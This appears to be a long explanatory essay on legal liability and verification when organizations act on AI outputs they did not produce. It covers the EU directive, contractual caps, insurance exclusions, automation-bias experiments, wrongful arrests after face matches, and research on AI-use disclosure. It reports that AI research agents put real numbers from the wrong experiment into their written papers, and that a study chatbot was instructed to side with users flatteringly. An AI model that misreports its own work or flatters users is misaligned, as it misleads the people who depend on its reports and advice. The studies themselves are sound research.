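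An AI output falls between the two. Suppose a laboratory builds an AI system to read blood tests and emails the results to clinics. The system misreads a test, a clinic prescribes too strong a dose, and the patient is injured. The laboratory could say that, like the newspaper, it sent only information. The patient could reply that the software was defective, since its purpose was to read blood tests correctly, and that the email was only how the defect reached her. Her argument seems better. The directive recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution", whereas a newspaper can be safe as a physical object even if its medical advice is wrong. No court has decided the point under the new directive.

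If she is right, the laboratory may be liable even though it never sold the software, because the directive counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. The laboratory's liability to the patient stays the same even if the clinic should have noticed the mistake, and no contract can limit it. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a label such as "AI-generated, please verify" would not protect the laboratory. If the case is too technical for her to prove the defect, she may only need to show that a defect was likely. The clinic is not liable under the directive because it neither made nor supplied the system, though she could sue it for negligence.

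Most harm from second-hand outputs is of a kind that the directive does not cover, however.

| Affected person | What the directive covers |
|---|---|
| Patient given the wrong dose | Injury, and lost earnings that result from it |
| Woman refused a mortgage | Nothing, because her loss is purely financial |
| Job applicant whom a score disadvantages by race | Nothing for the discrimination itself |
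| Man whose benefits stop over a false flag and who develops a medically recognised depression | Possibly the illness and its consequences, but not the lost benefits |
| Packaging maker that loses a customer | Nothing, because only natural persons can claim |

The directive leaves other claims intact, so each of these people can still use data protection, discrimination or negligence law. But the new rules will seldom help with a refused loan, a lost job or a wrongful arrest.

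### How a cap changes who pays

When two organizations cause the same harm, the victim can often collect full compensation from either. The one that pays may then ask the other for a contribution in proportion to the other's share of the fault.

Suppose a recipient pays a victim €100,000 because it acted on a wrong AI output. A court puts 60% of the fault on the source and 40% on the recipient, so the source should contribute €60,000. But the contract between them caps what the recipient can recover from the source at €10,000. The recipient therefore bears €90,000 of the loss, although it was only 40% at fault.

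The cap does not bind the victim, who never signed the contract. If the victim sues the source instead, the source pays €100,000 and claims €40,000 back from the recipient.

| Situation | Source bears | Recipient bears |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | €60,000 | €40,000 |
| Cap, and the victim sues the recipient | €10,000 | €90,000 |
| Cap, and the victim sues the source | €60,000 | €40,000 |
| Recipient has agreed to cover all claims against the source | €0 | €100,000 |

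The split in the second and third rows depends on which organization the victim happens to sue. Most victims will sue the recipient, both because it refused the loan or made the arrest and because they may never hear of the source.

Caps can also make the source less careful. A check that costs €200 per report and removes a 1% chance of this €100,000 loss would be worthwhile, since it prevents €1,000 of expected harm. A source that expects to pay 60% of the loss would cut its expected liability by €600, so it has good reason to check. If its share were capped at €10,000, it would save only €100, less than the check costs.

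In England, the recipient can claim a contribution only from someone who is also liable to the victim for the same damage. If the source owed the victim no duty, because she never relied on its output and no exception applied, the recipient has no contribution claim and must rely on its contract with the source, if it has one. A contract may return only part of the fee, as with Deloitte's partial refund to the Australian government, and the fee can be much smaller than the loss.

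English law does not let companies limit liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, and it requires many caps in standard terms to be reasonable. Courts are usually reluctant to set aside a cap that a large business agreed to. Buyers of scores and reports would do better to ask for a separate, higher cap for claims by third parties, since the size of those losses has little to do with the price of the report.

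### Insurers' AI exclusions

Insurance can pay the victim even if the organization at fault has little money, and insurers can charge less to companies that check AI outputs. But some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their cover. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

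Insurance exclusions for AI can affect organizations that receive AI outputs as well as those that run AI. W. R. Berkley's draft exclusion applied to claims arising from any use of AI, and one clause specifically included a failure to detect content that a third party had created with it. Under such a clause, a manufacturer that relied on a consultancy's AI-written market study could lose its cover even though it had no AI of its own, did not know the consultancy had used any, and so had little chance to prevent the loss.

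Insurers can cover many independent accidents because only a few happen in any year, but one faulty model can lead thousands of policyholders to claim at once. The Equifax settlement, which involves about four million people, shows how large a group a single coding error can affect. Insurers therefore have reason to share Cardozo's fear of unlimited liability. An exclusion limited to mass failures of a shared system would address that risk better than one that also removes cover for a single misread report.

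Specialised insurance for AI errors exists, and Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering it through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. This cover mainly suits organizations that know which AI systems they depend on. A recipient should therefore read its ordinary liability policy for exclusions that mention other people's AI, and ask whether its sources have cover of their own. In the capped example, a recipient with such an exclusion would have to pay the remaining €90,000 itself. If it could not, and the victim had no claim against the source, the victim would go unpaid.

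## Can recipients check what they receive?

In the negligence example, a €40 check of someone's payslips was enough to expose a wrong fraud flag. The case for putting duties on recipients depends on such checks working in practice. A duty to check protects the affected person only if a caseworker or detective can usually tell a wrong output from a right one. Otherwise, the duty mainly determines who is blamed afterwards, and protection has to come from the source or from information sent with the output.

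Most of the relevant experiments measure automation bias. Researchers give people advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong and count how often they accept it.

### Doctors who could consult ChatGPT

Forty-four doctors in Pakistan took part in a randomised trial between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside conventional references. For 22 of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

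*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the 22 doctors who received recommendations with planted errors in half the cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the doctors who received unaltered recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That average includes the cases without planted errors, so the loss on the cases with them was probably about twice as large.

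According to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. The doctors' training evidently did not protect them. But every doctor had access to advice, so the trial can't show how much of the gap came from being misled and how much from missing good advice. A doctor who ignored a wrong recommendation and reasoned alone might still score lower than one who was shown the right answer.

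### People who see only the result

The doctors had trained with such tools and chose when to consult one, but a recipient usually gets a finished answer. The closest experiment to that situation is in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), which tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles. Such caseworkers help people apply for food stamps and other benefits.

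The caseworkers answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the program's rules. Ninety-four of the caseworkers saw a chatbot suggestion beside each question, and the other 31 saw none. The researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%. They had prepared the suggestions in advance, so the caseworkers could not ask the chatbot anything.

Unaided caseworkers got 49% of the questions right, and those given chatbot suggestions scored 21 points higher on average. Even suggestions from the least accurate chatbots raised scores by 8 points.

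However, wrong suggestions made caseworkers less accurate. On the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38% without any suggestion and about 20% with a wrong one. The drop was largest on easy questions, which at least three quarters of the unaided caseworkers answered correctly. On those, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two thirds. Only four questions were that easy, so the exact figure is uncertain, but caseworkers plainly gave up answers they would otherwise have got right.

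The caseworkers also could barely tell how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its accuracy and their estimates was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. They said they followed about 70% of its suggestions, and their agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. They spent a median of 37 seconds on a question, compared with 38 seconds for caseworkers without suggestions.

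Caseworkers given a chatbot that was always right still answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, because they rejected many of its correct suggestions. Unaided caseworkers answered 22% correctly. Telling caseworkers to be more sceptical would not have solved the problem, because recipients who can't tell good outputs from bad ones will reject more of the good ones if they trust them less.

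Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to use Google or other tools, so their experiment measured how well people judge an answer by reading it. This limits what the results imply about a duty to verify, because a caseworker who opened the policy manual might do much better.

Experience helps people resist bad advice but doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The very experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation with 20 radiology residents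 in which those with more training had about 91% lower odds of automation bias, though this result needs to be tested in a larger sample.

Experiments may well exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine relied on paid online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to hurry. When experts did tasks resembling their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent.

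American judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial sometimes receive a risk score they did not calculate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the first randomised field trial of such a score, covering 1,891 cases. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their rates of wrong releases and wrong detentions did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it. This gives some reassurance that judges don't defer blindly, but it doesn't show that they can spot a wrong score, because judges who paid the score little attention would produce the same result.

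The same ambiguity affects *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, which reports a trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. Software did little better than guessing when the researchers tested whether it could tell which specialists' notes were about patients who had used the chatbot. The researchers call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. But the researchers planted no errors, and each specialist could question the patient directly.

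Researchers have hardly studied second-hand outputs in the strict sense. None of the experiments above measured how many errors decision-makers catch when they receive another organization's AI conclusion without the material behind it. The radiologists had the mammogram, the judges had the case file and the specialists had the patient. The OECD's *Future directions for BPA*, a chapter on behavioural research in public administration, says that such research is still needed to help civil servants use AI safely, but this concerns officials who have the tool. The experiments probably overestimate how well people catch errors when they receive only the result.

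### Fourteen wrongful arrests

Police practice gives rougher evidence on whether recipients check. Police policies and official disclaimers commonly warn that a face recognition match is only a lead. Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, list fourteen people whom American police wrongly arrested after a false match, and these cases can be used to examine what officers did after receiving the lead.

In eight of the fourteen cases, Yu and Wessler identify a specific fact that should have stopped the arrest. Four people, including Angela Lipps, lived far from the crime, and police appear not to have checked whether they could have been there. Police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for fingerprint and DNA results. The other three looked different from the suspect. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, Porcha Woodruff was heavily pregnant, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70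 pounds heavier than the suspect.

Kimberlee Williams's case involved the most intermediaries. In June 2021 she was accompanying her daughter on a food delivery to a military base in Oklahoma when guards found Maryland warrants for her arrest. Someone had impersonated bank customers in Maryland in December 2019 and January 2020 and withdrawn thousands of dollars. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of the thief to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name.

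The investigator told police in Montgomery County that software had identified Williams, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that she was a suspect in the Montgomery County case, so the copied lead looked to them like another force's finding. Detectives in all three counties compared photographs and thought the two women looked alike. None established where Williams had been, although she had posted on social media from Oklahoma, and she spent six months in jail.

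On this evidence, police almost never did any real checking after the warning, but a list of wrongful arrests would mostly leave out the cases where they did. If a detective phones an employer, learns that the matched person was at work and drops the lead, no arrest follows and the case never reaches the ACLU.

The list therefore can't give a failure rate. Suppose police wrongly arrest 20 people and 14 of the cases become public. Police might have received 2,000 false matches and caught 99% of them, or received 25 and caught only 20%. The list would contain the same 14 names either way. Telling these situations apart would require counting the searches, the false matches and the leads that detectives dropped, as well as the arrests.

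Fourteen is also a minimum, because some people never learn that a face search led police to them. Yu and Wessler say that Maryland police concealed this from the court when applying for Williams's warrant. The cases do show that a warning doesn't guarantee a check, even when the check would be easy. After settling a lawsuit over one of these arrests, Detroit stopped letting officers seek a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup. Indiana has a similar law. Such a rule is easier to enforce than "treat this as a lead" because it specifies a kind of confirmation that doesn't count.

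### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Written reports pose a different problem, because a recipient may have nothing to compare them with. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined research papers by AI agents. In the test they used, nine agents each ran follow-up experiments to fifteen recent scientific papers and wrote up the results. An AI judge had found that only 21 of the 135 resulting papers passed an integrity check.

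To test whether the agents had invented their results, the researchers sampled numbers from 18 papers and looked for the source of each in the agent's saved files. Of 211 numbers that reported a result, 158 came from the right place. Another 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. The other 6 were not in the files, though some may have come from calculations that the agent never saved.

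One paper gave 1.57 as the overhead of a quantum circuit, but in the files 1.57 was the number of seconds that one step had taken. Other papers reported a standard deviation as an average, or the result of a single run as the average of several. After correcting for the sample's deliberate overrepresentation of certain numbers, the researchers estimate that about 81% of unsupported numbers were real values in the wrong place.

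The most natural check, searching the files for the number, misses such errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared it with two better methods. One is their own program, which accepts a number only if the words around it in the paper match the label on the file entry and nearby false values don't fit equally well. For the other, they gave a language model the paper's text and the most likely file entries and asked it to decide whether to accept the number.

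| Method | Supported numbers accepted, of 158 | Unsupported numbers accepted, of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Search the files for the number | 158 | 50 |
| The researchers' program | 78 | 7 |
| Language model | About 150 | 19 |

The program is trustworthy when it accepts a number, but it leaves most of a paper unsettled. Most of the numbers it did not accept were correct, so a client that threw out every figure it couldn't trace would discard more good figures than bad ones. Combining the program with the language model works better. On a subset of 129 numbers, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were correct.

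These figures come from one set of scientific tasks, and the research team labelled the numbers itself. A correctly traced number can also come from a badly designed experiment. All three methods need the agent's files, so someone with only the finished paper can't use them. That person can check whether the paper's figures agree with each other and with published work, but those checks would not have exposed the 1.57. Deloitte's client in Australia was in much the same position, since it could test links but not see which evidence a sentence was based on.

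Asking another AI system to read the output does not make up for the missing files. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models summarised hospital stays from records that included AI-written notes. The main model carried errors from those notes into its summaries in 24.6% of cases in one version of the test and 16.1% in another. Five other models did so in 2.5% to 31.2% of cases. A hospital that received a summary with such an error would see two systems in agreement, although the second had taken the error from the first.

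### What makes a check feasible

Independent evidence matters most when recipients check an AI output. Court filings can be checked against published judgments, which are held in databases that neither side controls. In the *Campos* case, described in Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, a lawyer filed a brief that cited cases an AI system had invented. The opposing lawyer, who needed no knowledge of the software, searched for the cases, found nothing and asked the court to dismiss. The lawyer who filed the brief accused him of incompetence for failing to find them, and was later sanctioned. The article warns that ordinary proofreading often misses such errors because an invented citation can look normal.

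A study of law students, summarised in Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), found that AI was most useful on specific, well-defined tasks, particularly where the user could assess the output independently. Results for practising lawyers may differ. The recipient of a credit score cannot assess it independently until the borrower repays or defaults.

Time affects whether people use the evidence they have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, similarly reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify, and that explanations from the system don't reliably help and sometimes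 make people trust a wrong answer more.

Time pressure seems to make people's mistakes from wrong AI advice worse, if not more common. In a pathology experiment described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong AI suggestion about 7% of the time. Time pressure pulled people's answers closer to the wrong suggestion. It did not detectably change how often they switched, but the researchers saw too few such cases to rule out an effect.

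The order of work may also matter. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which West Point cadets and members of the public first made an identification themselves, then saw advice and could change their answer. They switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the caseworker experiment, which used a different measure. Still, a detective could easily write down a description of the person on the video before opening the match.

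The questions a recipient can ask depend on which inputs it can see. The numbers in *Beyond fabrication* could be traced only because the test's organisers had published every agent's files. Montgomery County's detectives had no such access, and did not even know who had searched for the thief's face. But extra material is useful only to people who can weigh it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some made better decisions than the algorithm, apparently by using details from the case file such as aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address predicts little.

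Finally, a person who finds an error has to be able to act on it. Judges have more authority to disagree than almost any other recipient, and the studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review report frequent overrides, with mixed results. In Virginia, judges who departed from a sentencing algorithm's recommendation tended to give longer sentences to Black defendants. Authority to disagree lets recipients act on their biases as well as their knowledge. None of the experiments described here varied how much authority people had, so the evidence for this condition is the weakest. A caseworker who needs a supervisor's signature to clear someone, but not to stop their payments, would presumably clear fewer people.

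Where these conditions are missing, the source can withhold outputs it has little confidence in. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians saw only some of a system's predictions. Withholding the rest reduced the harm from wrong predictions, but the clinicians missed more patients who had the condition. A benefits agency might accept more missed cases when flagging fraud, while a hospital screening for cancer might not.

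### The study that would settle it

A decisive study would need real recipients, outputs from another organization, and a way to find out whether each output was correct, including those the recipient rejected. Benefits offices that receive fraud flags from another agency would be a good setting, because payslips can show whether most flags are correct.

Researchers would randomly assign whole offices to different conditions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who becomes more willing to follow an algorithm's recommendation as more of the judge's cases include one, so randomising individual cases would be simpler but could give misleading results. One group of offices would receive only the flag, a second would also receive the inputs and error rates, and a third would receive all of these plus protected time and the power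 to close a case without approval. A comparison group would run the system itself, to show how much recipients lose by getting its output second-hand.

Each office would record its decision, but no payment would stop until independent investigators had examined the case without knowing what the office had decided. The researchers could then count the wrong flags each office would have acted on and the right ones it would have dismissed. They should also record what evidence staff consulted, since an office can reach the right answer by luck.

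The study need not be very large. Suppose offices with the flag alone act on 50% of wrong flags, and the extra information cuts this to 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about 170 wrong flags in each group. They would need more than that in practice, because colleagues tend to decide alike. In the benefits system described earlier, about 85% of flags are wrong, so getting 170 wrong flags would take roughly 200 flags per group. If only 5% were wrong, it would take 3,400.

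Staff who know that researchers are watching will probably check more carefully than usual, so the results would overstate how many errors recipients normally catch. If offices given only the flag still caught most errors, a duty to verify like the one in the 1988 Act would be enough. If only the offices given inputs and time caught most errors, the law should make sources send the inputs and make agencies pay for the time. If no group caught most errors, requiring recipients to check would protect almost nobody, and the source would have to be responsible for its flags.

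## Does telling recipients that AI was used change what they do?

AI labelling laws and proposals for provenance records are based on the assumption that recipients will rely on an output more sensibly if they know it came from an AI system. But recipients might trust every labelled output less, or carry on as before.

Suppose a company receives 100 AI outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong. It doesn't know that they came from AI, and it acts on 90% of each kind. If the outputs were labeled as AI-generated, the company could react in three ways.

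| Reaction to the label | Right outputs acted on | Wrong outputs acted on | Share of its actions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 72 | 18 | 20% |
| Trusts every output less | 56 | 14 | 20% |
| Gets better at spotting errors | 72 | 6 | 8% |

Disclosure achieves its purpose only if the company gets better at spotting errors. Trusting everything less prevents four wrong actions but also 16 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong action does more than four times as much harm as a missed right one. That may well be the case for arrests based on face matches, but it rarely is for market studies.

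### The trust penalty

The best-known evidence is in *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which reports thirteen experiments on tasks ranging from analytics to creative writing. People trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust fell by 16% among students whose professor used AI for grading, by 18% among investors when a firm's advertisements disclosed AI use, and by 20% among graphic designers' clients. It fell even among people who often used AI themselves. Schilke and Reimann found that trust still fell when they changed the wording of the disclosure, and whether disclosure was mandatory or voluntary.

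These experiments measured trust in a person, not whether anyone caught mistakes in that person's work. A follow-up by the same researchers, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), found that people saw the use of AI as unusual, inauthentic and a sign of weak commitment. Such doubts don't help recipients find errors, because a client who thinks a consultant was lazy will doubt the right figures in the report as much as the wrong ones.

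Experiments with news had similar results. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), 4,976 people in the US and UK rated headlines as less accurate when they were labeled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI system had written them. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labels on AI-generated images made people less willing to believe the accompanying news posts even when the claims were true. In *It Works When It Works*, however, labels on political images changed people's beliefs about how an image was made but not about whether it was true.

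People may penalize disclosed AI use less as it becomes normal. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. They randomly varied whether the author was described as junior or senior and whether the author was said to have used AI. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, while calling the author junior lowered both. Of the engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code. In an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, Gai and colleagues found that reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, but the lower ratings came from reviewers who had not adopted AI.

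The Microsoft engineers also did not leave more comments on code labelled as AI-assisted. So the label did not harm the people who wrote the code, but there is no sign that it made reviewers look harder for bugs. Some reviewers may not have noticed the label, which was part of a short message, and the researchers did not check whether they had.

Recipients increasingly use software to read what they receive, and that software can also penalize disclosure. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) changed only the statement about AI use in 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and had six AI reviewers rate the versions. Statements admitting help with writing, code or research made no significant difference. All six reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work, and three gave significantly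 lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had run the experiments and drafted the paper under the authors' review. In a simulated conference with one AI reviewer, the penalties from these three raised the share of accepted papers that were rejected by 8 to 18 percentage points beyond what a second review alone would have caused.

### Saying one thing and doing another

Lower trust does not always change behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take each person's side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A stronger banner, warning that it might agree with people even when they were wrong, made them trust it less. They were still about as sure they were right, and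 about as unwilling to make amends, as people who saw no banner.

These participants were judging their own quarrels, and a caseworker reviewing a stranger's file has less reason to welcome flattery. Still, the result is a reason not to read too much into experiments that only ask people how much they trust something.

Labels also affect the items that don't carry one. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts, six of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, half of these six carried a label. The labels made people more doubtful that the events shown had happened, by about 0.27 standard deviations. They also made people slightly more willing to believe the unlabelled images, including the fakes, though this effect was only about a fifth as large. The effect on each unlabelled image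 is small, but where most AI material arrives without a label, it applies to far more items than the direct effect of labelling does.

### What the disclosure contains

When a label doesn't explain how much the AI did, people have to guess, and they tend to overestimate it. The Decoder reports that Altay and Gilardi also told some participants what "AI-generated" meant. The scepticism disappeared when the definition said that AI had only improved clarity and style. People who got no definition reacted like those who were told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article.

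More detailed disclosures can prompt people to check sources. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave 40 readers AI-assisted news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure, or a paragraph that described what the AI had done, confirmed that a person had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Only the paragraph lowered trust. But readers spent a token to see an article's source more often with the one-line disclosure than with none, and most often with the paragraph.

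Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that disclosure leads to independent verification. The evidence is thin because there were only 40 readers, and in interviews they said that interest in the topic drove their checking more than distrust did. The experiment also can't show whether checking caught errors, because the token revealed only the original outlet's logo and headline.

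Accuracy figures have a clearer benefit when people can choose between systems. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 people 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score for each. The scores did not change how often people used AI, but they led people to choose better systems. The gain was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems.

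However, when nine of the ten systems were bad, three of those nine scored as high as the good one, so someone choosing by score had a one in four chance of finding it. A further 30 participants saw a second rating, for data quality, which identified every bad system. Even they handed over only about 58% of their decisions, and earned about 20% less than they would have by always using the good system.

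A recipient with a single fraud flag can't choose a different system, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't tell the recipient which flags are wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they got 49.8% of the questions right, though copying every answer should have scored close to 76%. Like the caseworkers in Los Angeles, they evidently rejected a lot of good advice. Participants did no better with explanations from the system, scoring 48.8%.

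Explanations can even make things worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when it explained its predictions, and much of the increase was on wrong predictions. A confidence level for each output is more promising, because it varies between outputs and so could help recipients decide which ones to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people were somewhat more confident in their own decisions when the AI system was more certain, whatever type of explanation they received. That would help recipients only if the system is right more often when it is more certain.

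An error rate may also affect who gets blamed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which mock jurors considered a case where a radiologist and an AI system had both missed a brain bleed. Half sided with the patient, but only a third did when told how often the AI system's "no bleed" results were wrong. A recipient could therefore benefit from having an error rate on file even if nobody used it to decide what to check.

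### How often sources disclose

Recipients can react only to disclosures they receive. He and Bu examined 164,579 full-text papers in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025). According to *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), about 70% of the journals they studied had a policy on AI, but only about 0.1% of the papers published since 2023 disclosed its use. Leysen and colleagues cite He and Bu's estimate that, for each paper disclosing AI use in early 2025, roughly 40 showed statistical signs of it.

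*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that the medical journal JAMA Network Open requires authors to disclose AI use, but few had done so. By March 2025, a detector was flagging AI-generated text in 11.2% of the journal's articles. Some of these are probably false alarms, because the detector had flagged up to 2.2% of a month's articles before AI writing tools became popular. It may also have missed some articles, because it flagged only 40% of those whose authors disclosed using AI.

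Newspapers disclose just as rarely, though they are often under no obligation to do so. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) audited 200 articles that a detector had flagged as AI-generated and found that 96.5% did not disclose AI use. Readers had some reason to want to know, since flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely as others to contain invented claims.

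Researchers can measure undisclosed AI use in journals and newspapers because anyone can read them. Police narratives and consultants' reports often stay in private files, where undisclosed use may be discovered only by accident, as it was when an academic looked for the sources cited in a Deloitte report.

A compulsory question about AI use seems to elicit more disclosure than a general policy. ICLR required authors to disclose their use of language models in 2026, and 64% of submissions included a statement. For 2027 it made an AI-use section mandatory, and Leysen and colleagues found no submission in a random sample of 160 that reported using no AI. Machine learning researchers may be unusually comfortable admitting AI use, though, and many of the statements are vague. For example, "assist with writing this paper" could mean fixing the grammar or drafting the text.

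### The incentive to hide

People have reason to hide their use of AI if disclosing it makes others trust them less. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations and offered the best of them better-paid work. Some knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the evaluator would also see how often they switched to the AI's answer. The second group switched less often (26.2% of the time, against 30.5%) and was less accurate (76.4%, against 79.1%).

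Their fear was justified. Almog had returning workers rate each other, and they penalized three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, although they earned more by choosing accurate partners. The workers could not hide their use of AI, so they used it less. For a consultant with a chatbot on a personal phone, it is easier to use it and not mention it.

People who don't disclose their AI use aren't always making a calculated choice. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a survey of 777 researchers, which suggests that some don't disclose because they consider their use appropriate or normal. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) describes a "ghostwriter effect", in which people play down the AI's part in work they think of as their own.

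Schilke and Reimann found that AI use damaged trust more when someone else exposed it than when the user disclosed it, and *Disclosure Dilemma* reports the same for health messages whose source had not admitted using AI. If admitting AI use lowered a client's trust in a consultancy by 20 points and exposure lowered it by 40, hiding it would lose less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure was below 50%. For most people who write journal articles, that chance appears to be far lower, and better detection is one way to raise it.

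### Detecting AI text

Software has become much better at detecting AI-written text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models and the commercial detector Pangram on about 36,000 documents. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts known to be written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. The best models were right about 80% of the time on texts that AI had written or edited but whose ideas came from a person.

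Police supervisors, by contrast, did no better than chance. In the earlier example, AI drafted 100 of 1,000 police reports. Software with these rates would catch about 97 of the 100, or perhaps 80 if officers had supplied the substance, and would probably flag none of the other 900. Gemini's false alarm rate was higher on recent news, at around 0.5%, which would mean four or five reports wrongly flagged. The tests did not cover police reports, whose stock phrases might cause more false alarms.

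In *Style as a Confound* (2026), AI detectors wrongly flagged from under 1% to nearly 100% of human-written academic texts as AI-generated, depending on the detector. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) reports that seven detectors tested in 2023 wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English speakers, though current systems may do better.

Even good detectors have trouble with mixed authorship and deliberate evasion. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% of abstracts from 2013 to 2015 after AI had lightly edited them, and 80% of recent ones. King County's prosecutors refuse any AI help, so they would count those flags as correct, but a journal that allows language polishing would be accusing authors who had followed its rules. When tools rewrote AI text to sound human, fewer than 4% of the rewritten abstracts remained detectable.

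Like hidden marks, detectors are no help with a score or a face match.

### What to disclose, and how to test it

The evidence is weakest for a bare statement that AI was involved, which often lowers trust in good and bad work alike, or changes nothing. There is better evidence for saying which steps the AI performed and where to find the underlying source, mainly because this seems to prompt checking. Accuracy figures help recipients who can choose between sources. Stating what a named person checked, and against what, lets whoever supplies the work report something to their credit instead of just admitting that they used AI, but none of these experiments tested that wording.

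They also tested individuals, and an organization may respond differently. It can turn an error rate into a rule, such as checking every flag from a system that is wrong more than one time in ten, which makes the result depend less on each caseworker's judgment. It can also lose the disclosure, if the label is only on a covering email and the caseworker sees only the flagged name.

Adding one more group to the trial of benefits offices proposed earlier could settle much of this. That group's flags would carry only a sentence saying that an AI system had produced them. The trial would have to be larger, because it needs enough right flags as well as wrong ones to distinguish better judgment from general distrust. If only 15% of flags are right, collecting 170 right ones takes about 1,100 flags per group, while collecting 170 wrong ones takes 200.

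A second trial would test the suppliers. A government that buys many consultants' reports could randomly split its suppliers into two groups. It would ask one group whether they used AI, and the other which figures and references a named person had checked, and against what. All the suppliers would agree in advance to let auditors see their working files and the logs of their AI tools. The auditors could then compare the answers with the logs and count the false references in each group's reports.
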